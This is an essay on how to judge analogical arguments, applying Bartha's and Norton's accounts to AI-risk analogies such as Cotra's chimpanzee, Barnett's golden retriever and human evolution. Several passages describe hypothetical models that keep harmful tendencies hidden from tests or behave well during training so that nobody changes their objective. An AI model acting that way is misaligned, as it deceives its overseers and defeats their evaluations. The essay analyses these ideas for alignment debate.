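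The argument passes if we know that at least one critical feature has a counterpart in the target and we don't know of any that lacks one. A known lack is a critical difference, and one is enough to defeat the argument. Differences in features that the explanation doesn't use have no effect. The swan argument fails before we compare the source with the target, because no connection in the source leads from the formal properties to the flocks.

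Bartha's worked example is from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, and the question is whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The first step is to prove the result for a rectangle with sides *x* and *y* and keep track of what the proof uses.

- The perimeter is 2*x* + 2*y* (assumption A), and it is fixed (B). So *x* + *y* = *c*, where *c* is half the perimeter, and *y* = *c* − *x*.
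- The area is *xy* (C), which is therefore *x*(*c* − *x*) = *cx* − *x*².
- As *x* goes from 0 to *c*, the area starts at zero and ends at zero (D), so it is largest somewhere in between.
- At a maximum inside the range, the slope of a smooth function is zero (E). The slope here is *c* − 2*x*, so *x* = *c*/2, and *y* = *c*/2 as well. The rectangle is a square.

Bartha's list of critical elements has A, B, C and E. D is also necessary, since a slope of zero could otherwise mark a minimum. Now each of them needs a counterpart for a box with sides *x*, *y* and *z*:

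| What the proof uses | Counterpart for boxes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A: the perimeter is 2*x* + 2*y* | the surface area is 2*xy* + 2*yz* + 2*zx* | holds |
| B: the perimeter is fixed | the surface area is fixed | holds, by the terms of the question |
| C: the area is *xy* | the volume is *xyz* | holds |
| D: the area shrinks to zero at the extremes | a very flat or very thin box has almost no volume | holds |
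| E: the slope is zero at a maximum inside the range | the slope in each direction is zero at such a maximum | holds |

There is no critical difference, so the conjecture about cubes deserves investigation. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways that sound essential, such as having volume and six faces, but none of these differences blocks the argument.

In this case we can also check the answer. Let *k* be half the surface area, so that *xy* + *yz* + *zx* = *k*. Solving for *z* gives a volume of *xy*(*k* − *xy*)/(*x* + *y*). Setting the slopes in the *x* and *y* directions to zero gives *k* = *x*² + 2*xy* and *k* = *y*² + 2*xy*. So *x* = *y*, which makes *k* equal to 3*x*² and *z* equal to *x*, and the conjecture is true.

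One easily overlooked choice in this example is the counterpart of the perimeter. The encyclopedia entry uses surface area, while Bartha's 2020 paper refers to boxes with a fixed "perimeter", which could mean the total length of the edges. Surface area encloses a box as a perimeter encloses a rectangle, but total edge length, like a perimeter, is a simple sum of lengths. The cube has the largest volume under either reading, but an arguer can't usually count on different counterparts leading to the same conclusion.

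The other choice is which proof to use. The area also equals ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, which is largest when *x* = *y* because *x* + *y* is fixed. This proof doesn't use D or E. So a feature is critical only to a particular explanation. When experts disagree about why something happened in the source, as biologists sometimes do about evolution, anyone using the analogy has to say whose explanation the mapping relies on.

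An argument that passes gives us a reason to take its hypothesis seriously, and Bartha claims no more than that. He asks us to imagine a time when we knew only as much about the source as we now know about the target. Dismissing the feature we later found in the source would have been a mistake then, and we are now in the same position with the target, so we shouldn't dismiss the feature there either. Someone might still find a second source that shares the same critical features but lacks the inferred one, which would cast doubt on the explanation drawn from the first.

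The tests are also easier to pass when people know less. If an explanation has eight critical features, the argument passes even if we know only that one has a counterpart in the target and know nothing about the other seven. Mill rejected Reid's argument about life on the planets because so much about them was unknown, while the philosopher Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because its conclusion was so modest. Bartha also ranks the arguments that pass, using criteria that include how many of the similarities are known. But anyone arguing about an AI system that hasn't been built yet should report how many critical features are unknown, as well as whether the argument passes.

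### Norton's local facts

Norton doesn't think any scheme of this kind can separate good analogies from bad ones. Each time philosophers repair a scheme to deal with a counterexample, they add notions that need rules of their own. Hesse's causal condition needs a test for causation, and Bartha's model also needs standards for explanation and statistical inference. Eventually someone has to judge the case without a rule. Norton concludes that an analogical inference is good only if some particular fact about both cases makes it good. He calls that fact the "fact of analogy".

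His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo watched through a telescope as sunlight advanced across the moon. Bright points appeared in the dark part ahead of the edge of the light, then grew and joined the lit part. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain peaks while the plains below are still in shadow, so Galileo inferred that the bright points were peaks.

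He also worked out how high they were. Some points appeared more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter ahead of the edge, which is a tenth of its radius. A ray that grazes the surface at the edge and goes straight on to the peak forms one side of a right-angled triangle. If *R* is the moon's radius, *d* is the distance along the ray and *h* is the height of the peak, then

(*R* + *h*)² = *R*² + *d*²

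With a radius of 1,000 miles and a distance of 100, the height is just under five miles. Galileo's own figure was four.

The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on both bodies. Given that fact and the moving points of light, the existence of mountains on the moon follows by geometry, however similar or different the Earth and the moon are in other ways. Norton notes that Galileo could also have used a person turning their head in a lamplit room, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. The only risk is in accepting the fact. Galileo suspected that a layer of dense vapour surrounded the moon, and he had to assume that it didn't bend the light enough to create the bright points. A different analogy from the same observations failed because some depressions on the moon looked like seas on Earth but contained no water.

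An analogy can also rest on a dependence whose exact form nobody knows. Bartha adapts an example about used cars. If a buyer's valuation depends only on a car's age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, two cars that match on all six have the same value to that buyer, and we can infer the value of one from the other without knowing how the six factors determine it.

Norton thinks physicists already treat analogies as facts to test. In the 1930s they compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf's textbook on nuclear physics lists three similarities, such as the volume of each being roughly proportional to its number of particles. It also lists two differences, including that quantum mechanics governs the particles in a nucleus while those in a drop move classically. Blatt and Weisskopf calculated what the model implied and compared it with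 measurements, rather than weighing one list against the other. The predicted energy levels were too far apart, but the same model, with the same similarities and differences, did well on fission. It implies that a nucleus with *Z* protons and *A* particles in total is stable only if *Z*²/*A* is below about 42. The figure for uranium-238 is 92²/238, or about 36, which is close enough to the limit to explain why uranium splits so readily.

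Bartha accepts Norton's account of Galileo, who had good reasons to believe in the shared optics before he drew any conclusion about mountains. But often the shared regularity is itself in question. One theorem covers rectangles, boxes and their counterparts in higher dimensions, and it would count as the fact of analogy. Yet nobody needs it to see that the conjecture about cubes is promising, and anyone who already had it wouldn't need the analogy. Similarly, the physicists who compared atoms with tuning forks had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate in that way, and the comparison was their reason for looking. Under Norton's theory, people in this position should find a fact of analogy, but the theory doesn't explain how to judge the argument before they have one.

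Norton (2021) replied in *Author's responses* that he was asking what makes an inference good, not describing how scientists find good analogies. On his account, a true fact of analogy supports the inference even when the scientist can't state it, and without such a fact the inference is a fallacy. The tuning-fork argument therefore had no warrant, which he thinks is the right result. He also allowed that a partly formal account like Bartha's could be useful in practice. Norton (2026) still holds that background facts are what warrant inductive inferences.

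The two accounts suit different conclusions. Bartha's tests are better suited to deciding whether a hypothesis deserves investigation. Nineteenth-century physicists faced that decision when they considered looking for whole-number ratios among the spectral frequencies, decades before anyone could know whether Norton's condition was met. But Bartha's tests can show only that a hypothesis is worth investigating. Someone who wants to say that it is probably true needs evidence for the shared fact that doesn't come from the analogy itself, as Galileo had.

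### Questions to ask about a relation

Someone who proposes to carry a relation over from source to target should be able to answer these questions about it:

- Which explanation of the source feature uses this relation, and would the explanation still work without it?
- Does the relation make the inferred feature more likely or less likely?
- Do we know that its counterpart holds in the target, know that it fails, or not know?
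- If it fails, does this particular conclusion depend on it, or only some other conclusion that people draw from the same analogy?
- What single fact about both cases would justify the inference, and is there evidence for that fact apart from the analogy?

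## Writing out a mapping for an AI analogy, step by step

Nobody seems to have published a table of this kind for the animal and evolution analogies that alignment researchers use most. *Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) is the closest published example. It uses Hesse's and Gentner's terms and sets out two columns, with machine-learning systems as the source and economic entities such as corporations as the target. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects AI analogies in a spreadsheet. The procedure below combines Hesse's columns, Gentner's rules for matching relations and Bartha's critical features.

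Writing out a mapping takes seven steps. Step 4 fills in the last two columns of the form, and each of the other steps has at least one row of its own.

| Step | Source | Target | Status | Evidence and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conclusion, and what the analogy is for | – | | – | – |
| 2. Things, in pairs | | | – | – |
| 3a. Relations, one to a row | | | | |
| 3b. Causal relation that joins them | | | | |
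| 5. Critical differences | | | | |
| 6. Candidate inference, with the kind of AI system | – | | inferred | – |
| 7. Finding that would withdraw it | | | – | – |

The worked example comes from a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in March 2023. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, repeated a comparison she had heard on an art podcast between making AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be cute and charming, but however well you raise it, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett asked why she had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been just as valid.

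### Step 1: the conclusion and its purpose

Barnett distinguishes three uses of an analogy: explaining a new concept, giving someone a mental picture, and serving as one example in a reference class, from which people estimate how often something happens. He thinks the first two are generally bad as arguments, even when they explain something well, and that the third is weak until somebody makes it rigorous. For a written mapping, it's convenient to merge his first two uses and add another, showing that something is possible.

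*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the evolution analogy to explain. It first describes the mechanism directly: a model may get a low loss by searching for good answers itself, in which case it has its own objective, which has to agree with the loss only on the training data. It then mentions human evolution in one sentence, as a famous example. An analogy like this one, which could be deleted without changing the argument, doesn't need a table.

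An analogy can show that something is possible, because one real case is enough to refute a general claim. If someone believes that any animal raised kindly and gentle when young will stay gentle, one hand-reared chimpanzee that attacks its keeper proves them wrong. Someone who says "we trained it carefully and it behaves well, so it's safe" is relying on a similar general claim, and needs to say what makes AI an exception.

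By Barnett's standard, an arguer who uses an analogy to support a probability should look for all the relevant examples, including those that suggest the opposite conclusion, and work out the base rate from the whole set.

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, describe another use of analogies, which they call generative. After Watson and Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, the physicist George Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a coding problem: how to translate a four-letter alphabet into a twenty-letter one. This gave biologists methods to try, though it didn't predict any particular property of DNA. Ratti and Zuchowski interpret the comparison between machine learning and drug testing in the same way. Both fields rely on associations and have little theory behind them, and their practitioners often can't explain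 why something works. Medicine manages the resulting risks with randomised trials. The comparison makes such trials sensible to try in machine learning, but it doesn't show that they will work there. The chimpanzee comparison could also be generative, if somebody proposed copying the precautions that zoos take.

Cotra seems to have been showing a possibility, since she said that the animal "could" attack and that good rearing doesn't "necessarily" matter. Barnett agrees that the chimpanzee works well for that purpose. He objects to using it to show that misalignment is plausible, or as a mental model of what AI is like. Writing down the purpose therefore resolves part of the disagreement, because the existence of gentle dogs doesn't refute a claim about what could happen.

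The rest of the example uses the stronger claim that a capable AI's good behaviour during training is weak evidence that it will behave well later. Barnett disputes this claim, which Cotra might or might not defend.

### Step 2: the things in each domain

The source contains a chimpanzee, its ancestors, its keeper, its upbringing and its adult life. The keeper fairly clearly corresponds to the developer. The other pairings require choices, and the most important one is which stage of an AI's development corresponds to the chimpanzee's birth.

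One option is the moment before training starts, when the weights are random. Then all of training counts as upbringing, and the model inherits little except the design of its network. This choice has the advantage of leaving out nothing the developers did. The other option is the end of pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining then corresponds to the chimpanzee's ancestry, and later training corresponds to its upbringing. This fits the analogy better because the keeper receives an animal that already has tendencies, and developers begin later training with a model that also has some. Cotra gives an example of such a tendency in the interview. If you ask a model that has only learned to predict text why the sky is blue, it may reply with more questions, such as why it rains, because questions often come in lists on the internet.

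The worked example uses the second option. The first leaves the chimpanzee's inherited impulses with almost no counterpart, which weakens the argument considerably even before anyone looks at evidence.

"Growing up" is also ambiguous. An adult chimpanzee is the same individual as the baby, but when people talk about AI "growing up" they often mean that a company replaces one model with a more capable one. Here it means that developers deploy one particular model and give it enough access to do serious harm.

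The list should also make clear whether each item is a thing or a process. Ratti and Zuchowski found this ambiguity in the work of Alex London, who proposed the medical comparison in 2019. Some of his passages compare AI systems with drugs, while others compare the methods for building and checking AI systems with the methods for testing drugs. Ratti and Zuchowski chose the second reading, and their conclusion about trials depends on it.

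### Step 3: the relations and the cause

Each relation should be a full sentence that names the paired things. For example, "can overpower its keeper" is a better entry than "dangerous". Giving the rows short names instead of codes also helps. Ratti and Zuchowski label reliance on associations p1 and lack of theory p2, but later in the same discussion cite p1 for the lack of theory.

The chimpanzee analogy has four relations, which we can call *upbringing*, *early gentleness*, *inherited impulses* and *strength*. The causal relation has to say which of these produce the attack, and there is more than one candidate:

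- The chimpanzee has inherited impulses that its upbringing didn't remove. Cotra says that chimpanzees and lion cubs probably understand objects much as we do, but have "impulses and motivations that we don't share and don't understand".
- Natural selection made the animal competitive and aggressive. *The Selfish Machine* traces selfishness and the hunger for dominance to natural selection, and notes that optimists about AI think comparisons with evolved creatures break down at exactly this point.
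- The keeper misread the animal. In Cotra's stories, something frightens the chimpanzee on the day it attacks, and a more knowledgeable keeper might have seen the danger.

The first explanation is the broadest. It requires only that the tendencies came from somewhere other than the upbringing, so it could apply to a system with no evolutionary history. The second is better grounded in biology but much harder to transfer to AI. The third would lead instead to the conclusion that developers should learn to recognise warning signs. The example uses the first because it is closest to what Cotra said.

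A lion cub might need a different explanation again, since a lion may treat a person as prey. A mapping that uses both animals should give each its own column.

### Step 4: status and evidence

| Relation | Chimpanzee | Language model | Status | Evidence and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | its keeper raises it and encourages gentleness | its developers reward answers that people rate highly | positive | Cotra's account of training, March 2023 |
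| Early gentleness | it is gentle toward its keeper when young | it behaves well in its developers' tests | differs from model to model | the test results for the model in question |
| Inherited impulses | it has impulses that its upbringing didn't remove | it has harmful tendencies from pretraining that later training didn't remove | neutral | mixed |
| Strength | as an adult, it can overpower its keeper | in use, it can do serious harm before people can stop it | differs with the model and its access | tests of that model's abilities |
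| Cause | its impulses and strength lead to an attack when something frightens it | its remaining tendencies and its access lead to serious harm when it meets an unfamiliar situation | neutral | for the source, stories that name no case |
| Later conduct | it attacks its keeper | it harms people | inferred | – |

The evidence column applies to the source as well as the target. Cotra mentions several chimpanzees that killed the people who raised them, but she doesn't identify the chimpanzees or say how many hand-reared ones never attacked anyone. Her examples may be enough to illustrate a possibility, but a claim about probability would need the number of attacks and the number of hand-reared chimpanzees.

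An arguer with only a little evidence about a row can mark it positive or negative, according to which way the evidence points, or leave it neutral and describe the evidence. Marking it makes the table more decisive, but leaving it neutral is better when the evidence comes from easier cases than the one at issue. The row on inherited impulses is an example. Later training stops models from answering a question with a list of questions, so it can remove some tendencies from pretraining. But that tendency is harmless and easy to see. A tendency that appears only when a model has unusual access is harder to find and therefore harder to train away.

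The mapping needs dates because the target changes so fast. The term "language model" refers to quite different systems in 2023 and 2026, while chimpanzees are much the same in both years.

### Step 5: critical differences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a critical difference from English negligence law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who had become ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably hurt her and she had no chance to examine the contents first. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse, even though a lift is nothing like a bottle of ginger beer. The critical difference arose in the case of a workman injured by a defective crane, where another court refused to apply the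 principle because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

We can use the same test on the differences between a chimpanzee and a language model. Having no muscles isn't critical, because a model can do harm in other ways. Models also learn from human writing, and Cotra accepts that this gives AI systems concepts much like ours, perhaps closer to ours than aliens' would be. But her explanation of the attack depends on motives, and she thinks the chimpanzee's basic understanding of the physical world is already similar to ours. So on her account, sharing concepts isn't a critical difference. Learning from human writing would be critical if it also gave models human-like motives, but we can't infer that from the fact that they understand our words.

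A third difference is that developers can change every weight in the model, while a keeper can't change a chimpanzee's genes. This is a known difference, but it is critical only if changing the weights removes the tendencies in question. The arguer should list it here and mark its importance as unknown, because calling it critical or leaving it out would assume an answer about whether training works.

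The target also has a feature that the source lacks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes a model that has its own objective and understands that it is being trained. Such a model might behave well during training so that nobody changes its objective. Baby chimpanzees presumably aren't gentle for that reason, so early good behaviour is less reassuring in an AI than in a chimpanzee.

### Step 6: the candidate inference

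The inference should name a kind of AI system, because "AI could turn on us" could mean almost anything. The arguer has three main choices:

- A model that exists now gives a claim that people can check soon, but it may have little to do with the systems that prompted the worry.
- A class of models defined by how developers make them is broader and still testable.
- A hypothetical system far more capable than people is closest to what many alignment researchers fear, but evidence about it is necessarily indirect.

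The second is usually the best compromise. With the pairings chosen above, it gives:

*If a language model learned from human text and its developers then trained it with human ratings, it may keep harmful tendencies from pretraining that don't show up in their tests. If it then gets access to something dangerous, those tendencies may lead it to do serious harm. Its good behaviour in the tests is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to give it that access.*

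The last sentence is the conclusion from step 1, and the first two say why it would be true. The passage is much longer than "it's like raising a chimpanzee", mainly because it states claims that the short version left the listener to infer. One is that the tendencies come from pretraining. A critic who thinks the real danger comes from later training, because it rewards whatever impresses the raters, can now see that the analogy is about a different problem.

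### Step 7: what would withdraw it

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S. Researchers had previously seen this only with morphine, so he conjectured that meperidine might relieve pain as morphine does. This conjecture was specific enough for further tests to refute. If they had shown that meperidine did not relieve pain, the analogy would have failed, even though both drugs made mice curl their tails. The tests showed that meperidine relieved pain in rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans.

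A mapping can fail on the source or target side. On the source side, records of hand-reared chimpanzees might show that most attacks followed illness or mistreatment, which would undermine the explanation that inherited impulses caused them. This would be easier to investigate than anything about AI, but a defender of the analogy could look for another animal. On the target side, researchers might find that later training reliably removes harmful tendencies, including ones that a model has reason to hide and ones that appear only in situations the training didn't cover. That would be harder to establish, but it would count against every version of the argument that uses the same row.

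Either finding means that the analogy no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. An entry such as "if advanced AI turns out to be safe" is useless, because once we know that, we no longer need the analogy.

It is best to fill in this row before looking for evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched when researchers start constructing data that fit it. Cotra herself calls analogies "really leaky" and says the field badly needs empirical tests that can tell possibilities apart.

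### The same table with a golden retriever

Barnett's animal also has a non-human mind, and people also raise it from infancy. Most of the table carries over:

| Relation | Chimpanzee | Golden retriever | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | people raise it and encourage gentleness | people raise it and encourage gentleness | developers reward answers that people rate highly |
| Early gentleness | gentle when young | gentle when young | behaves well in tests, if it is a good model |
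| Inherited impulses | nobody bred its ancestors to live with people | people bred its ancestors to live and work with them | unknown: does training choose its tendencies as breeding does? |
| Strength | can overpower an adult | can injure an adult but rarely overpower one | depends on the model and its access |
| Later conduct | may attack its keeper | rarely attacks its owner | inferred |

The rows for upbringing and early gentleness are the same for both animals, so they can't explain why the two analogies lead to opposite conclusions. Strength differs, but it affects how much damage an attack does more than whether the animal attacks. Replacing the retriever with a larger gentle breed, such as a Newfoundland, would also remove most of that difference, and most people would still expect the dog to be safe with its owner.

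That leaves the inherited impulses. A chimpanzee's keeper and a retriever's owner both encourage gentleness, but breeders selected only the retriever's ancestors for it. Cotra and Barnett can agree on everything in the two animal columns and still disagree about which animal AI resembles. In the interview, Cotra says that making AI is "much more like breeding or raising" than like designing a tool. Her phrase combines two things that this table separates, because a chimpanzee in someone's house has only been raised, while a retriever has also been bred.

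Barnett thinks the lack of breeding is a serious weakness in the chimpanzee analogy, because gradient descent selects for the behaviour developers want. This is partly right, since training changes the model's weights directly and developers choose what to reward. But breeding gives people what they select for, which isn't always what they hoped for, and some breeders selected dogs to fight. A breeder can also see whether a dog is gentle, while a model's work can be harder to judge. Cotra points out that by 2023 AI companies were already struggling to find contractors who could judge the code that models wrote, and a rater who can't tell good work from bad may reward the wrong thing.

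*You Are What You Eat* (2025) provides some evidence about this row. It argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and so affect a model's internal structure and its behaviour in new situations only indirectly. This doesn't by itself favour the chimpanzee, because dog breeders also work indirectly. They choose parents by looks and behaviour, and they produced reliable dispositions this way long before anyone knew about genes. But they had thousands of years to do it, and the dogs lived among people throughout, so breeders were selecting in the same conditions in which they later relied on the result. Developers have to rely on models in situations that their tests didn't include. The row should stay neutral for now, and neither animal can settle it, since each analogy assumes one of the two answers.

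Barnett says it is hard to know why Cotra chose a chimpanzee, but he suspects the choice was selective, because a retriever would plausibly have undermined her thesis. He makes the same complaint about people who compare AI training with human evolution rather than with the learning a person does in their lifetime. In Cotra's defence, she and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also discussed Google Maps, the economy and corporations, so listeners heard several competing pictures. Barnett replies that Google Maps is a weak alternative, because informed optimists don't think of AI that way.

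Another objection is that the retriever is the more selective choice, since people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of species. But the base rate depends on whether the reference class is all species, the species people have tried to domesticate, or the individual animals people have reared. The objection matters only if the analogy is meant to support a probability. In that case, the sample should include both animals and many others, and record whether people bred each one. Barnett would prefer that people rely less on analogies altogether, but his retriever is useful here because it shows which row to investigate.

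### Common faults

When the causal row of a mapping is empty, a list of similarities is followed directly by the conclusion. LaCroix and Bengio's table, for example, lists three similarities between machine-learning systems and economic entities: both are adaptive and optimise a reward under constraints, both ought to benefit society, and both have the problem of getting an agent to do what somebody else wants. The table's conclusion is that implicit specifications, such as broad principles, will work better than explicit rules in the economy because they do in machine learning. None of the three rows gives a reason why they work better in machine learning.

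The paper does give a reason elsewhere. The function that a deep network computes consists of so many simple pieces that no manageable list of rules could reproduce it, and moral judgement is probably similar. If we add this reason to the table, we can look for its counterpart in the company. A network learns its implicit specification from a huge number of scored examples, whereas a company receives very few rulings from courts and regulators, which might be a critical difference. LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that they haven't listed any negative analogy, and without the causal row it would have been hard to know which differences to list.

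The chimpanzee analogy has the same fault if the only entry in the causal row is that the animal is "alien". That word describes the feeling that we can't predict the animal, but it doesn't name anything that would cause an attack.

**One item may have two counterparts.** This shows up as a cell that contains "and" or "or", or as a word whose meaning changes between rows. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) counts training data, features of a model's architecture and fine-tuning objectives as genetic information that models share. In his interview with Cotra, Wiblin likens random mutations to small changes in a model's weights, so the weights are the counterpart of the genome. Either pairing may suit its purpose, but an argument can't use one to show that selection is powerful and the other to show that developers can't control what selection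 produces. In the chimpanzee analogy, "adult" would have two counterparts if it meant a model with more access in one row and that model's more capable successor in another.

A label in the mapping can hide a conclusion. The most common example is "goal", and LaCroix and Bengio's phrase "seek to optimise some reward" can mislead in the same way if somebody applies it to the trained model. It is safer to describe what the system tends to do and in which situations. The analogy's own verbs can cause the same problem. "Raised" suggests that training can't change a model's basic tendencies, and "bred" suggests that it can, so using either word fills in the disputed row without evidence. "Trained with human ratings" avoids this because it implies neither answer.

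**A row that is true only of today's systems.** In March 2023 Cotra explained that models were still poor at long sequences of easy steps. Signing up for a web service might take 20 steps, and a person gets each one right about 99.99% of the time, while models managed something like 80 or 90% on many tasks. If errors are independent, the chance of completing all 20 steps is *p*²⁰, where *p* is the chance of getting one step right:

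- For *p* = 0.9999, it is 99.8%.
- For *p* = 0.9, it is 12%.
- For *p* = 0.8, it is 1%.

Someone filling in the chimpanzee table that month could reasonably have written, as a critical difference, that a language model can't carry out a harmful plan with many steps. The entry would have been accurate and enough to defeat an inference about the models of early 2023. It would have been very little evidence about later models, because a small improvement in *p* greatly increases *p*²⁰. At 99% per step, the chance of completing all 20 steps is already 82%. Writers usually make this mistake by stating a limitation in the present tense, without a date, to support a conclusion about systems that nobody has built yet.

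## Four ways to map human evolution onto AI training

In the chimpanzee analogy, the keeper fairly clearly corresponds to the developer, but people dispute even the main pairing in the evolution analogy. Those who agree about most of the biology have mapped it onto AI in at least four ways, which lead to different conclusions about what an AI will want.

### The argument in its defenders' terms

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread, both through its own offspring and through those of its relatives. Natural selection favours genes that do well by this measure, but people mostly want things like good food, sex and friendship. Among our ancestors, those who pursued these things tended to leave more descendants. Today people can often have them without leaving more descendants, for instance by using contraception. Defenders of the analogy think a model may likewise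 learn to pursue things that went along with a good score in training, and keep pursuing them when the two no longer go together.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a more technical version in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They considered an outer process that searches for a system, which may also do some searching. If the system judges possible actions by its own standard, that standard has to agree with the loss only on the training data.

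Hubinger and colleagues also suggested why humans didn't evolve to aim at fitness, even though evolution selected for it. Early humans could taste food and feel pain, but they couldn't learn about genes from experience. A brain that aimed at fitness would have needed an inborn model of heredity, which would be a lot to specify in DNA. They noted that machine learning seems to differ from evolution in this respect.

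Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, predicts more confidently that AI systems will care about odd and specific correlates of their training signal, and by default about nothing that humans value. He compares this to human tastes in food. People ended up with many particular tastes, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted, instead of a preference for whatever food they believe will increase their fitness.

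The most developed version comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think natural selection and gradient descent are alike in that both blindly adjust a system's inner parameters to produce some required outward behaviour. They don't claim that the two processes are the same, and they warn that raising AIs in simulated hunter-gatherer tribes wouldn't produce anything recognisably human.

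These writers are defending one or both of two conclusions:

- The weak conclusion is that a process that selects for X can produce something that has goals but doesn't want X.
- The strong conclusion is that an AI will probably not want what its developers train it to want.

One real case is enough for the weak conclusion, and humans seem to be one. Even peralice (2026), in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, accepts the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion also requires that whatever caused human wants to diverge from fitness also operates in AI training, strongly enough to make a mismatch likely. The four mappings differ on what that cause was.

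### The four mappings side by side

| | A: training as evolution | B: the genome as code | C: Ev the designer | D: a context as a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pairs | evolution with gradient descent; the brain with the trained model | the genome with the training code; within-lifetime learning with training | Ev with the programmers; within-lifetime learning with training | evolution with training the weights; within-lifetime learning with in-context learning |
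| Fitness | the loss or reward | what the engineers want the code to achieve | what the programmers want the AI to do | the loss or reward |
| The learner | the trained model | the model during training | the model during training, and perhaps afterwards | the model at work on one task, with its weights fixed |
| Liking ice cream | a goal that went along with good scores | a goal the model learned because training rewarded it | a result of the reward that the programmers didn't foresee | an aim the model picks up during the task |
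| The modern environment | deployment | a new training run on different data | a world that AIs have changed while nobody supervised them | tasks unlike those in training |
| Candidate inference | in deployment, the model may pursue something other than a good score | the model's goals will be closely related to what training rewarded | AIs left to themselves will come to care about things their programmers didn't expect | a model in use may take up aims that training never scored |
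| Assumption exposed | selecting genes and setting weights miss their targets for the same reason | the reward is a good guide to what the engineers want | nobody intervenes after the launch | in-context learning can create new aims |

### A: gradient descent in the place of evolution

This is the mapping that most people have in mind, and one of its critics defined it most carefully. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. According to Byrnes, anyone who models its development on evolution is committed to three things:

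- *Outer and inner.* People write and run an automated search, such as gradient descent, and the search finds another algorithm.
- *Outer as lead designer.* The search does most of the design work. It doesn't just adjust a few settings in a program that people wrote and understand.
- *Inner as AGI.* The algorithm that the search finds is the AGI by itself, and it can answer questions while the search is switched off.

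Evolution and the human brain have all three features. Byrnes illustrates the third by noting that people don't wait to have a few generations of descendants before answering a hard question.

Byrnes expected AGI to have two of these features but not all three. Automated search is the best way to produce programs that need little compute and are too complicated for people to write, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles and may run for weeks on a supercomputer, so Byrnes expected people to keep designing them by hand.

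Byrnes was arguing about how people would build AGI. He wrote that he had no idea which route would make safe AGI easier, and he expected serious problems with an AI's goals on both. Critics of the evolution argument often cite the essay, but it doesn't show that an AI will have the goals its developers train it to have.

Today's language models come closer to having all three features than Byrnes expected AGI to. They clearly have the first, they have the third whenever their weights stay fixed in use, and they have the second to some degree. People designed the network and the learning rule, but training determined what the weights compute, including the ability to learn in context, and nobody fully understands the result. Byrnes acknowledged in an update that automated search had produced a kind of learning algorithm in GPT-3, an early large language model, but he doubted that this kind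 would be enough for AGI. His doubt matters less for the argument about goals, because a system can have goals that nobody intended without being an AGI.

A more damaging objection to this mapping, from peralice, is that evolution produces a genome, and with it a general type of animal, while a training run produces one particular AI. What a particular adult is like also depends on everything that has happened to them since conception. No genome could guarantee that people in every environment would grow up wanting something as abstract as the spread of their genes. We learn little from evolution's failure to find such a genome, because brains that want this could still exist, and a process that adjusted brains directly might find them. The equivalent task in AI would be to determine a model's goals by choosing only its network design and training settings, which, as peralice says, nobody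 is trying to do.

Figures from Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how much the two processes differ. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store, so the genome comes to about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, all of which gradient descent adjusts directly. At two bytes each, the weights occupy 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

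Yudkowsky and Soares accept all this and argue that it makes humanlike values less likely in an AI. Our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly and honest. A small genome can't hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the simplest way to make people seem like good friends was often to make them good friends. A network trained by gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so training can produce friendly behaviour without whatever makes a friendly person sincere.

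This argument is reasonable, but it uses a different analogy from the ice-cream argument. In the ice-cream argument, fitness stands for what developers want, and human tastes are the failure. In the friendship argument, sincerity stands for what developers want, even though it is one of the ways humans departed from fitness. The small genome matters to both arguments, but in opposite directions. If it explains why evolution couldn't make people want fitness, then gradient descent, which has far more room, might do better. If it explains why people are sincere, gradient descent might do worse. The two explanations are compatible, because a process with more room might be better at both instilling a goal and producing a convincing imitation of one. We can't learn from evolution which of these gradient descent tends to do, because evolution never had that much room.

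A reply posted under peralice's essay offers another defence, which is that the underlying argument doesn't depend on evolution. According to the reply, a low loss shows that a model did well on the training data but not how it did so, and without studying the model we can't infer much about how it will behave elsewhere. Human evolution is just one example of this problem. This seems right, but it supports uncertainty about whether a trained model shares its developers' goals, so it counts equally against anyone who is confident that it does or that it doesn't.

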